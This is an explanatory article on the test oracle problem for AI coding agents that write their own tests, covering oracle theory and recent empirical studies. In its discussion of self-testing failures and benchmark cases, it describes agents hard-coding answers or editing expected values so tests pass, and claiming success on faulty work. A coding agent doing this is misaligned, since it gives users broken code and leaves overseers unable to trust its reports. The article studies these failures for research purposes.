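# The test oracle problem when AI coding agents write their own tests

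## What is the test oracle problem, and what changes when an agent writes its own tests?

In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It can be a value the tester wrote down in advance, a second program, a mathematical rule or a person looking at a screen. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a correct oracle with a reasonable amount of effort. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1970s. For much of that time, effort was a large part of the problem because somebody had to work out the right answers, often by hand.

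A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and decides when a software task is done. It can write a program and its test suite, including the expected results, for very little money. But those expected results may be wrong, because an agent that misunderstands the task while writing the program can misunderstand it in the same way while writing the tests. Every test then passes even though both the program and the tests are wrong.

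### A test is an input plus an oracle

An online shop's specification, the written description of what its program should do, might set shipping at 5 euros and make it free when the order total is 50 euros or more. Its last clause defines the total as the amount after discounts. A test of the shipping function needs an input, such as a subtotal of 49 euros with no discount, and the fee the function should return, here 5 euros. Without the expected fee, there is no way to tell whether the function's result is correct.

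The opening principle of Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, in the extract that appears as O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, is that every test case must include a description of the input and a precise description of the correct output. Myers argues that, for psychological reasons, a tester who hasn't specified the output beforehand will probably mistake a plausible wrong result for a correct one.

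Generating test inputs is easier than checking whether the outputs are correct. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) looked back on nearly four decades of research into generating inputs automatically and noted that none of those advances settled how to check the outputs.

An oracle can err in two directions. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, write the oracle as a predicate o(t, p), which is true when program p passes test t, and compare it with the truth about how p behaves on t:

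- The oracle is complete if it accepts all correct behaviour: p is correct on t ⇒ o(t, p).
- The oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour: o(t, p) ⇒ p is correct on t.

An oracle that accepts every output is complete but useless. One that accepts only 1⅓ is incomplete if it rejects a program that prints 1.3334 in a setting where that precision is fine. Testers use the term "false oracle" for a test like this, which rejects correct behaviour because its expectation is wrong. Staats and colleagues think sound oracles are rare in practice, because an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and miss faults that appear in the others. So the common claim that a program is at least correct on the tests it passed holds only if the oracle is sound.

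### Where oracles come from

In *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* (2008), the computer scientist William Howden traces the term "test oracle" to his own 1978 chapter, "Introduction to the Theory of Testing". In a passage that DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015) quotes, he described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. The requirement that the mechanism be external is hard to meet when a coding agent writes its own tests.

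In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs for which no test oracle seems to exist. She called them non-testable because people write them "in order to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues). She suggested that the best course might be to write a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and compare the outputs of the two.

Howden later settled for partial knowledge of the correct output instead. For example, when a program merges two sorted files, the output must be as long as the two inputs combined. A check like this can expose wrong output but can't prove that output is right. Howden tried one on a program that summed financial records account by account and sometimes carried one account's subtotal over into the next. The check easily exposed the fault by comparing the number of financial reports in the output with the number of accounts that had financial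 records. That number of accounts came from the generator that built the test data, so it didn't depend on the program under test. He judged the check simpler and cheaper than a second version of the program.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups. Specified oracles accounted for 317, derived oracles for 245 and implicit oracles for 76. The other 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge.

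| Kind of oracle | Source of the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal specification | Pushing an item onto a stack that is not full, then popping it, must give back the original stack |
| Derived | Documents, earlier versions, other programs, known properties | Last month's release charged 5 euros for the same order |
| Implicit | General knowledge about software | The program must not crash |
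| Human | A person's judgement | The shop's owner reads the receipt and sees that the fee is wrong |

These oracles vary widely in what they can judge. A crash detector works on nearly any program but can't determine whether shipping should cost 5 euros. A formal specification could settle the fee, but most projects have none, and existing specifications go out of date quickly. The survey counts ordinary prose documentation as a source for derived oracles, but is cautious about automating its use because natural language is ambiguous and documents are often incomplete. In practice, mostly people used these documents, not automated tools.

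Language models changed that part. For most of the period the survey covers, a person had to read two sentences about shipping and write down an expected fee. An agent can now do this, but the sentences are still ambiguous.

### Regression oracles

The easiest expected value to obtain is the one the program already produces. A tool can run the program, record the output and write it into a test as the expected result, which is called a regression oracle. *Augmenting Automatically Generated Unit-Test Suites with Regression Oracle Checking* (Xie, 2006) addresses the lack of oracles in automatically generated tests, which come only with inputs. Xie's tool, Orstra, ran such tests, observed the program's states and turned them into assertions, statements that must hold when the same test runs on a later version. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains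 that EvoSuite and Randoop, two classic test generators, also assert current behaviour.

This works well for catching unintended changes. If the last version charged 5 euros for a 49-euro order and the new one charges nothing, somebody should look into it. But the method assumes that the earlier version was right. According to Barr and colleagues, a repair that doesn't change the desired behaviour can keep the old oracle, a new feature needs additional expectations, and a changed requirement needs new expectations that override the old ones where they conflict.

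If the recorded version already contains a fault, the tool can record a wrong output as the expected one. Suppose the shop's program compares the undiscounted subtotal with 50. An order of 60 euros with 20% off comes to 48, so shipping should cost 5 euros, but the program returns 0 and the tool records 0. The test passes now and will fail once someone fixes the program. *Hallucination to Consensus* (2025), a paper on generating Java tests with several language models, describes regression oracles as effective for detecting changes between versions but liable to mask existing bugs.

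Common ways of grading generated tests make this worse. If the grade depends on whether a test passes and runs the changed code, a test that expects the code's faulty behaviour scores well because it does both. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* makes this point and cites earlier findings that language models, too, tend to record what a program does instead of what it should do. Howden met a similar problem in 2008 when building checks for interactive programs, and wrote that using the program's own state to validate its behaviour is circular reasoning.

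### One agent reads, builds and tests

An agent need not copy the program's output to end up in that circle. To see why, it helps to separate what the customer wants, what the document contains and what the agent took it to mean. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, provide a notation for this, in which the builder is the agent that writes the program:

- R is the requirement, what the shop's owner wants.
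- S is the specification, the text that the owner hands over.
- Ŝ is the builder's reading of S.
- P is the program.
- T_b is the set of tests that the builder writes, each a pair (x, o) of an input x and an oracle o.

For the work to be right, P must satisfy S, and S, together with some assumptions about the environment in which P runs, must deliver R. But the builder has only its own reading, Ŝ, from which it produces both P and T_b. It keeps editing until P passes T_b and any other tests it can see, then reports that the task is done.

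Suppose a coding agent writes the shipping function but overlooks the last clause of the specification, so its code compares the undiscounted subtotal s with 50. The agent also writes three tests.

| Input (subtotal, discount) | Fee the agent expects | Fee the program returns | Correct fee under S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 20%) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (50, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (49, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three pass. The expectation for (60, 20%) is wrong, since the customer pays 48 euros and should be charged for shipping.

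It is worth working out exactly where the two readings part. Write the discount as a fraction d. Under S, shipping is free when s(1 − d) ≥ 50. Under Ŝ, it is free when s ≥ 50. The two give different fees only when

50 ≤ s < 50 / (1 − d).

With no discount that range is empty, so (50, 0) and (49, 0) could not have exposed the mistake. With 20% off, it runs from 50 up to 62.50, which includes 60, so the agent had picked an input that can reveal the bug. But it wrote the wrong expected result for that input, so searching for better inputs would not have helped.

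The test is also wrong in both ways that Staats and colleagues describe. It accepts the faulty fee of 0, and if another programmer later corrects the function, it will reject the correct fee of 5. A reviewer who sees only the test file cannot tell whether the agent derived 0 from a misread specification or ran the program and copied the result.

### Three ways self-testing fails

The shop example shows a shared misreading, in which one wrong interpretation of the specification shapes both the program and the tests, so that they agree. This can happen even when the agent tests carefully and isn't trying to game anything. Adding tests does not help if their expected values come from the same Ŝ, because each new test only checks the program against the same misreading.

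Human programmers do this too. Myers advised them against testing their own programs, partly because, as the University of Auckland's *Myers' testing principles* (2015) quotes him, "the programmer will carry the same misunderstanding into tests". The traditional solution was to have someone else write the tests. A second agent can do this only if it does not pick up Ŝ, for instance by reading the builder's code or explanation. Sion and April add that two copies of the same model may share some errors even when they work separately, because they had the same training.

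A different failure can occur when an agent optimises for passing the tests, because it will stop at any program that passes. A test suite samples a small part of the possible inputs, so far more programs pass it than satisfy S. Suppose that the shop's owner had supplied the test (60, 20%) with the correct fee of 5. The agent's program returns 0, so the test fails. The agent could reread the specification, find the clause it missed and fix the program. It could also add a line that returns 5 whenever the subtotal is 60 and the discount 20%, or open the test file and change the 5 to a 0. Any of these changes would make the test pass. The last two are possible even though the oracle was correct and came from outside the agent, because the agent could see the expected answer and edit the test file.

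Hidden tests, which check the same specification but which the builder never sees, give a way to measure the damage. Sion and April define an evaluation gap:

Δ = Pr[P passes the visible tests] − Pr[P passes the hidden tests].

A positive Δ means that success on the visible tests overstates how often the programs are correct. Δ is only as reliable as the hidden tests, whose expected outputs must also be correct.

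In the remaining failure, the program starts out correct, but its tests omit a behaviour. Suppose the agent reads the last clause correctly and compares the discounted total with 50, but its only tests are (50, 0) and (49, 0). Both expectations are correct. Months later another agent tidies up the function and compares the undiscounted subtotal instead. Both tests still pass because neither includes a discount, and customers with discount codes stop paying for shipping they owe. This is the only one of the three failures that Sion and April, who set out the distinction, saw in their own experiment.

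These problems need different remedies. More varied tests can fix an omission of inputs, provided their expected values are correct. Hiding the tests keeps the agent from fitting its code to them, and locking them keeps it from editing them. None of these remedies fixes a misreading shared by the code and the tests if the expected values in the new or hidden tests come from the agent that misread the task.

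All of this assumes that S is correct, and it may not be. If the owner wanted gift vouchers to count towards the 50 euros but the document treats them as discounts, a program that follows the document will charge people who should not pay. Tests whose expected results come from S can't find this error, so someone who knows R has to notice it.

Barr and colleagues treated the human as the final source of oracle information when everything else fell short, but people are becoming harder to rely on for this. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a study of oracles written by language models, links the problem's growing importance to non-experts who rely on generated code but cannot reliably validate it. For experts, the difficulty is volume. Sion and April argue that line-by-line review cannot keep pace with what agents produce. People then fall back on the results of tests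 written by the same agent that wrote the code.

The question to ask about any check on agent-written code, whether it is a test, a second implementation or a rule about how outputs should relate, is where its right answer comes from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a systematic literature review, classifies the field by much the same question, which it calls "source of authority". An expected value can come from the shop's owner, an older release or a separate reading of the specification, and each can be wrong in its own way. The 0 that the agent wrote as the expected value for (60, 20%) came from the same reading of the specification that had already produced the bug.

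## What do tests written by coding agents actually check?

In the shop example, the agent misread the specification and wrote a test that expected a fee of 0 for a 60-euro order with 20% off. That test has a wrong oracle because it compares the fee with an incorrect number. Many other tests that agents write have a missing or weak oracle. They pass as long as the program doesn't crash, or they check only that it returned some result. Both kinds of test pass on the faulty program.

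### Tests with a missing or weak oracle

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for oracles in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 2,807 GitHub repositories. The coding agents OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code had written these pull requests. The researchers combined all the changes to each test file in a pull request into one patch, which gave them 86,156 patches. They then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing frameworks and sorted the patches into eight categories.

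| Category | What the added lines contain | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | No assertion | Calculate the fee and stop |
| Weak 2 | Only a check that something exists | The fee is not empty |
| Weak 3 | Only true-or-false assertions | The order qualifies for free shipping |
| Weak 4 | Only a check that the code made a certain call | The function called the discount service |
| Weak 5 | Only a comparison with a stored snapshot | The receipt matches last week's copy |
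| Strong 1 | A comparison with a value | The fee is 5 euros |
| Strong 2 | A check of an error, a type or what a result contains | A negative subtotal raises an error |
| Strong 3 | Two or more kinds of strong check | The fee is 5 euros, and a negative subtotal raises an error |

The weak categories accounted for 80.2% of the patches. Another 11.3% compared values, and 5.7% combined several kinds of strong check.

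The 80.2% is a share of patches, and a patch holds only the part of a file that changed. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of good assertions, the patch counts as weak, so the figure doesn't show that four in five of the agents' test files check little or nothing. Newly created files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. Among those, the share with strong oracles ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure depends heavily on its results. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have changed a lot since.

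The classification is also purely syntactic. The automatic classifier agreed with two of the researchers' hand labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches, but even a perfect classifier of this kind would misjudge some tests. If a function returns only yes or no, a true-or-false assertion checks its whole output, yet it counts as weak. The agent's assertion that wrongly expects 0 euros would count as strong because it compares a value. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in this category contains an equality check but may not check the right property.

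Their study has no human baseline, and comparisons with human-written tests are more favourable to the agents. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories and compared those that involved an agent with those that showed no sign of one. Within the same repository, and allowing for the size of the change, the odds that a newly added test had an oracle were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. Developers also worked on those pull requests, so the higher odds can't be credited to the agents alone.

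In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), 14.63% of the assertions in agents' tests were weak, slightly more than in human tests. This is compatible with the 80.2% figure, which is a share of patches. A patch with no assertions counts as weak but doesn't affect the share of assertions that are weak. In the same study, 11.58% of agents' assertions fit no recognised pattern, compared with 1.46% of humans', so a search for known patterns may miss more of what agents check.

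Agents can also leave a weak oracle in place when the program changes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. The agents work in response to failures, so they have no reason to look at a test that passes.

### How an expected value comes to follow the code

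The shop's agent has to do some interpretation to get an expected fee from the specification, but it can get an exact answer for any input from its own code. Even if it uses the specification and writes the correct fee of 5, the test will fail on the faulty code, and the agent may decide the test is wrong.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, measured how the code under test affects language models' judgement of assertions. They gave models a test and a Java method, which was either the original or a version with a small injected fault, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. The fault didn't change which assertions were correct, so a model judging by the intended behaviour should have accepted the correct ones equally often in both cases. When shown the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions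 alongside correct code and 47% alongside faulty code. A later revision of the paper adds GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, which did much better overall, but its acceptance rate fell further, from 92% to 65%.

The models' explanations support this. One model rejected a correct assertion, writing that the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code it was given. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change this. Descriptive names helped, probably because a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" shows what the test's author intended. When the researchers replaced such names with "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

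Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied a task closer to a coding agent's workflow than judging someone else's assertions. They had five models write solutions to programming tasks and kept only the faulty ones. They then asked for tests under different conditions, and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution. Models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same session as the faulty code, and 25% when they started a new session with only the task description.

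Detection was on average only 1.9 percentage points higher when the model saw the description alongside the code than when it saw the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the five models. So an agent that can see both the specification and its own code may still take its expected values mostly from the code. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions, didn't close the gap either. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions without the code worked better than the original descriptions with it.

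Detecting 25% of faults is still poor, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. They discarded any that more than half of the benchmark's tests exposed, and kept the least exposed fault for each task. Repeated misreadings probably also contribute, because the faulty programs came from models working from these same descriptions. Hiding the code stops a model from copying the code's behaviour, but the model can still misread the description in the same way.

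In a smaller experiment, seeing more code helped models write assertions that compiled, but there is no sign that it helped them work out the right answer. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) gave two older models test inputs known to trigger 36 real Java bugs and asked for the missing assertions. Showing the models the whole buggy class raised the share of correct oracles from 41% to 54%, which seems to contradict the findings above, but it also raised the share that compiled from 49% to 76%. Dividing the correct share by the compiling share shows that about 83% of the compiling oracles were correct without the class and about 70% with it. The models had no task description, so they could infer the intended behavior only from names and comments, such as a comment on one buggy method that described a deep copy the code did not make.

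### Wrong outputs and invalid inputs

An agent's tests could also miss faults because their inputs never trigger the faulty behaviour. To check for this, Konstantinou and colleagues recorded in the 2026 study how often a test's input made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, regardless of the test's assertion. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. The other tests triggered faults but missed them because their assertions specified the wrong result.

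Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, found the same weakness in tests that a model wrote without seeing any code. They asked GPT-4.1-nano for complete tests from the descriptions in seven benchmarks and examined the incorrect ones by hand. On six of the benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the errors were wrong expected outputs, and the rest were bad inputs. On the seventh, none of the errors came from the input. The model had no code to copy these mistakes from. It had to work out the expected outputs itself and often got them wrong.

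Nexus tries to correct wrong expected values by having several agents debate each one. It then runs the values against a program that a model writes from the problem description, and revises those that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the share of correct expected values from 80% to 94% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the share rose from 46% to 57%, leaving 43% wrong.

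Invalid inputs become a bigger problem when a tool revises tests according to how many faults they seem to catch. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, using two small Qwen models and programming contest problems. On a separate set of 114 problems, where three accepted solutions agreed on the answer, the expected outputs written by the models matched it only 28% of the time for one model and 50% for the other.

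A common shortcut is to replace the model's expected output with the output of one accepted solution. Liang and colleagues tried this on test suites they had expanded by mechanically altering the inputs and keeping the tests that exposed the most faulty submissions. The expanded suites appeared to catch 11 to 13 percentage points more faulty programs than the originals. The researchers then ran the other accepted solutions on the same inputs and removed every test on which they disagreed or failed. The improvement fell to about 2 points on the separate set of problems and disappeared on the problems used for development.

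Most of the removed tests had inputs that the problem statement did not allow. Two reviewers examined a sample, and the researchers estimated from it that both would judge 94% of these inputs invalid. In the shop example, a test with a 150% discount would have the same problem. The specification doesn't cover such a discount, so two correct programs may return different fees, and a tool that treats one program's output as correct will report a bug in the other.

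The researchers also let the models revise their tests over three rounds, showing them which faulty programs each earlier input had exposed. To test whether this information mattered, they gave the models a placebo with the same layout and similar totals but with the links between inputs and faults shuffled. One model scored 0.1 points higher with real feedback than with the placebo, and the other scored 0.5 points lower. On a further set of problems, scores were 2.0 and 0.3 points higher with real feedback, which the researchers judged inconclusive under a rule they had fixed beforehand. It is therefore unclear whether the models learned anything from the specific failures they saw. Unlike most software projects, contest problems also have several accepted solutions to check against.

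### What happens to wrong tests in a real project

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* studies such tests on 145 past pull requests to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The researchers planted small faults in the code these pull requests had changed, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines. It was given the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gave four possible outcomes.

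| Faulty code | Correct code | Share of tests | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 8–17% | The test enforces the fault |
| Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% | The test reveals the fault |
| Passes | Passes | 41–70% | The test cannot tell the versions apart |
| Fails | Fails | 16–37% | The test is invalid |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise that error.

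Tools of this kind would normally revise or discard even the small share of tests that revealed a fault, because they accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. The researchers kept the failing tests to count them. Otherwise, every test that reached the project would have passed on the faulty code, so none could have revealed the fault.

They then planted the same faults in later versions of the libraries, as if the faults had gone unnoticed, and reran the tests that enforced them. By the end of the history they studied, 83–91% of these tests still accepted their fault. Most of the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests came to detect their fault. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

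These faults were artificial, and a stronger model, or one given a written description of the change, might do better. It makes sense that wrong tests persist, since a test keeps its expected value until somebody edits it. A project therefore can't count on ordinary development to remove them.

### Why line coverage cannot reveal these problems

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Teams often use it to judge a test suite, and many test generators aim for high coverage. For a program P and a test (x, o), the lines that run depend only on P and the input x, because the oracle o checks the output after P has produced it. In the shop example, the coverage of the shipping function does not change if we change the expected fee from 0 to 5 or delete the assertion.

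In a 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average line coverage was above 95% for all five models, both when they wrote tests from the description alone and when they wrote them after the faulty code. Fault detection, however, differed greatly between the two conditions.

Checked coverage, a stricter measure introduced by Schuler and Zeller, counts a line only if its result can influence an assertion. *Silent Success* (2026) describes their example of a test suite with 83% statement coverage but 0% checked coverage, because no computed result reaches an assertion.

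A test may fail to check a line of code even when that line influences an assertion. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives the example of a method that decides whether two time intervals touch without overlapping. One test of the method uses overlapping intervals and expects false. If the part of the method that looks for touching ends always returned true, the test would still pass, because the overlap alone makes the method return false. A test with intervals that lie apart would expose the fault without covering any new code.

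The tool Veritas forces each decision in a program to go the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. Across eleven open-source Java projects, no test failed for 18% of the covered outcomes. In a sample of 22 such cases, about a third of the changes left the program's results unchanged, so they didn't reveal gaps in the tests, and half needed a new input rather than a stronger assertion.

This method finds missing and weak oracles, but it can't find wrong ones. For example, the agent's test wrongly expects a fee of 0 for the 60-euro order. Forcing the faulty comparison the other way makes the program return 5, and the test fails, so Veritas would count the behaviour as checked. Mutation score, a stronger measure than coverage that also works by changing the program, has the same limitation.

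### Different remedies for missing and wrong oracles

A tool can find many missing oracles without knowing what the program should do. Banik and colleagues suggest an automatic check that flags new test files with no assertions. They also found strong oracles in about 25% of patches from pull requests for bug fixes or tests, compared with 18% for new features. They infer that agents may write better oracles when the task explicitly includes testing, although the pull requests also differed in other ways.

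Requiring more assertions can backfire if the agent bases the expected values on what the code already does. If the code has a bug, those assertions can fail when someone fixes it, a problem that a test with no assertions doesn't create.

Fixing wrong oracles requires expected values from a source other than the code. The 2026 results of Konstantinou and colleagues support writing tests from the task description in a session where the agent has not seen the program, though this still misses most of the faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* recommends that reviewers compare expected values with the specification or the description of the change. It also advises toolmakers to report a failing generated test as a possible fault in the program instead of repairing or discarding the test. Under this advice, if the shop's agent had written a test that expected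 5 euros and failed, the tool would keep the test and ask the owner which fee was right.

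## What happens when an agent relies on its own passing tests?

A coding agent usually reports a task as done once its own tests pass, as the shop's agent did with its faulty shipping function. Two large experiments from 2026 suggest that these tests miss most mistakes.

### Agents that write more tests do not solve more issues

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from open-source Python projects. In each run, a model edited a project to resolve an issue, and the benchmark's own tests then checked whether it had succeeded. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets them run shell commands. Its standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide whether to write test files.

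| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 may be a stronger model than Kimi K2 Thinking, so this table can't isolate the effect of testing. The count also covers only new Python files with test-like names. It leaves out runs of the project's existing tests and quick checks typed at the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have tested much more often than 2.4% of the time.

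Changing the instructions gives a better comparison, because the same model attempts the same issues under both sets of instructions. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek not to write any. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files for 12 issues to writing them for nearly all 500. It solved 359 issues both times, although 27 of the issues it solved were different the second time. Gemini solved 5 fewer issues with the new instructions, DeepSeek 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

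Test files could still help. The confidence interval for Kimi's change without them runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The comparison is also uncertain because each model attempted each issue only once under each set of instructions, and some of the software versions differed. But if the files prevented many mistakes, removing them from most of Kimi's runs should have had a clearer effect. Removing them did save a lot of computation, since Kimi processed 49% less input text per issue.

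### Tests that print a value instead of checking it

The contents of the files may explain why they mattered so little. For the five models that wrote enough files to compare, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program, about five times the 8,796 assertions. Most of the prints showed a concrete result, such as a function's return value, and most of the assertions checked for an exact expected value.

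In the shop example, such a file might print 0 as the fee for a 60-euro order with 20% off. Nothing fails, because the file contains no expected fee. The agent has to decide whether 0 is right, and an agent that overlooked the last clause of the specification will think it is. Myers's rule of writing down the expected output first is meant to prevent this mistake.

The large number of prints suggests that agents use these files to explore the code at least as much as to verify it. Chen and colleagues also link the prints to program comprehension, or finding out what existing code does. This helps an agent fix a bug in an unfamiliar project, but it can also learn what the code does by reading it or running a few commands, so forbidding test files may not greatly reduce the number of issues it solves. The evidence is indirect, because counting print statements doesn't show how an agent used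 the output. An agent could work out the correct fee from the specification first and then compare it with the printed one, but the file would contain no record of that judgement for a reviewer or another agent to check.

### Twenty requests without feedback

SWE-bench Verified grades one change at a time. In practice, people often ask an agent for another change, and then another, without carefully checking the earlier ones. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this with a benchmark of 280 chains, each made of 20 requests, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers once made and wrote tests for. The benchmark handles each request as follows:

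1. The agent receives a description of the request in a fresh conversation, together with the code as its previous request left it.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes and submits the result.
3. A separate program runs hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones that still apply.
4. Whatever the result, the agent hears nothing about it, and the next request begins.

Cuadron and Gupta call a submission a silent miss if it fails the hidden tests for its own request. The shop's agent would have a silent miss if it submitted its shipping function and a hidden test required 5 euros for the discounted 60-euro order. Hidden tests from earlier requests can also show that a submission broke something that worked before.

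The ten models completed 51% of the chains on average. A chain counted as complete if the code passed every applicable hidden test after request 20. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. When requests were taken one at a time, the agents completed about 95% of them.

The drop from 95% to 51% looks dramatic, but much of it is arithmetic. If an agent fails each request with probability h, independently of the others, its chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is

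(1 − h)²⁰.

With h = 0.05, this is 36%. In the experiment, just under 40% of attempts had no failure at any step. A constant failure rate of roughly 3% to 6% per request, depending on the model, closely reproduces the results. The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent later repaired the damage. So low chain completion doesn't by itself show that one mistake leads to others, which Cuadron and Gupta tested separately.

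The hidden tests are an oracle too, and they can be wrong. Language models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the descriptions from the developers' tests. Models from three families then checked that each description covered what the tests required, but no human has reviewed the descriptions yet. When Cuadron and Gupta had models diagnose the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts, the models attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. About one failure in six may therefore be due to the benchmark. However, the diagnoses are uncertain, and another model or attempt had passed almost all the disputed requests from correct code, so passing them was possible.

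### A passing run barely lowers the risk

The agents ran a test command before 97% of the 55,487 submissions in the first attempts. Hidden tests failed 8.6% of all submissions, either for missing the request or for breaking earlier behaviour. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed. Cuadron and Gupta also report that 59% of the failures followed a passing run, which implies that submissions without a passing run failed about 9% of the time.

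Testing can still help the agent, which may have found and fixed several faults before its tests passed. Its code might have been worse without the tests. But once the agent has finished, a passing run is only slight evidence that the work is correct.

Cuadron and Gupta compared 300 silent misses with 300 correct submissions from five models in an earlier version of the experiment. The agent's last test run had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the correct submissions. Agents had written a test file, even a temporary one, in only 22% of the misses, perhaps partly because their instructions told them not to modify tests. In half of the misses that followed a passing run and a claim of success, the agent had run the project's whole test suite, so the passing tests included many that human developers had written. Those tests can be correct without checking the new behaviour.

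In at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent submitted its work even though a test that later failed in the hidden run was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own output. In these cases, the agent had relevant evidence of a fault and didn't act on it, so a better test would not have been enough. The real number may be higher, since agents often print only a summary of their test results.

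Agents also test the wrong part of a program. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 75.3% of failed runs either had no relevant check of what the user would do or tested something else in its place, such as an internal helper function. In one example, an internal routine passed its custom test while the live service kept its old behaviour. The shop's agent could make the same mistake by correcting and testing a fee function that the checkout page never calls.

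### Two failures behind a passing suite

Cuadron and Gupta traced two cases, chosen for clarity and not at random. The first involves cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. In request 8, GPT-5.6 had to add three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to turn it into a command. Two of them also had to work when used alone. In request 9, it had to make all three work together on one function, with no mention of using one alone.

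By then the agent was in a new conversation and had no memory of request 8. It found the decorators in the project's latest change, which it had made itself, and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that neither worked alone any more. All 41 application tests and the hidden test for request 9 passed, but two hidden tests for request 8 now failed, and they kept failing for the rest of the chain.

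Breaking earlier behaviour accounted for 44% of the first failures in a chain, and in 85% of those cases the agent broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. The agent had written that behaviour itself, but the hidden tests covering it weren't in the project. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in place. This raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean data. The tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on, so the improvement may not come only from the agent breaking less earlier behaviour.

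Acting on a failing test can also be a mistake, as the second case shows. In lkml, another Python library, requests 2 and 3 required output without a certain colon, but two of the project's old tests still checked for it. Claude Fable 5 saw those tests fail while working on request 4, which had nothing to do with the colon. It confirmed that they had failed before its change, put the colon back "so all tests pass", and reported that all 87 tests passed. The old tests had become false oracles, and satisfying them undid the correct work from requests 2 and 3. The agent fixed this three requests later.

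### Building on an unnoticed mistake

Suppose the shop's owner next asks for a message telling customers how much more they must spend to get free shipping. The agent reads the existing function, assumes the shop's rule uses the subtotal before discounts, and writes a message that shows the wrong amount to anyone with a discount code. It may follow the new request carefully and still fail because of the earlier mistake.

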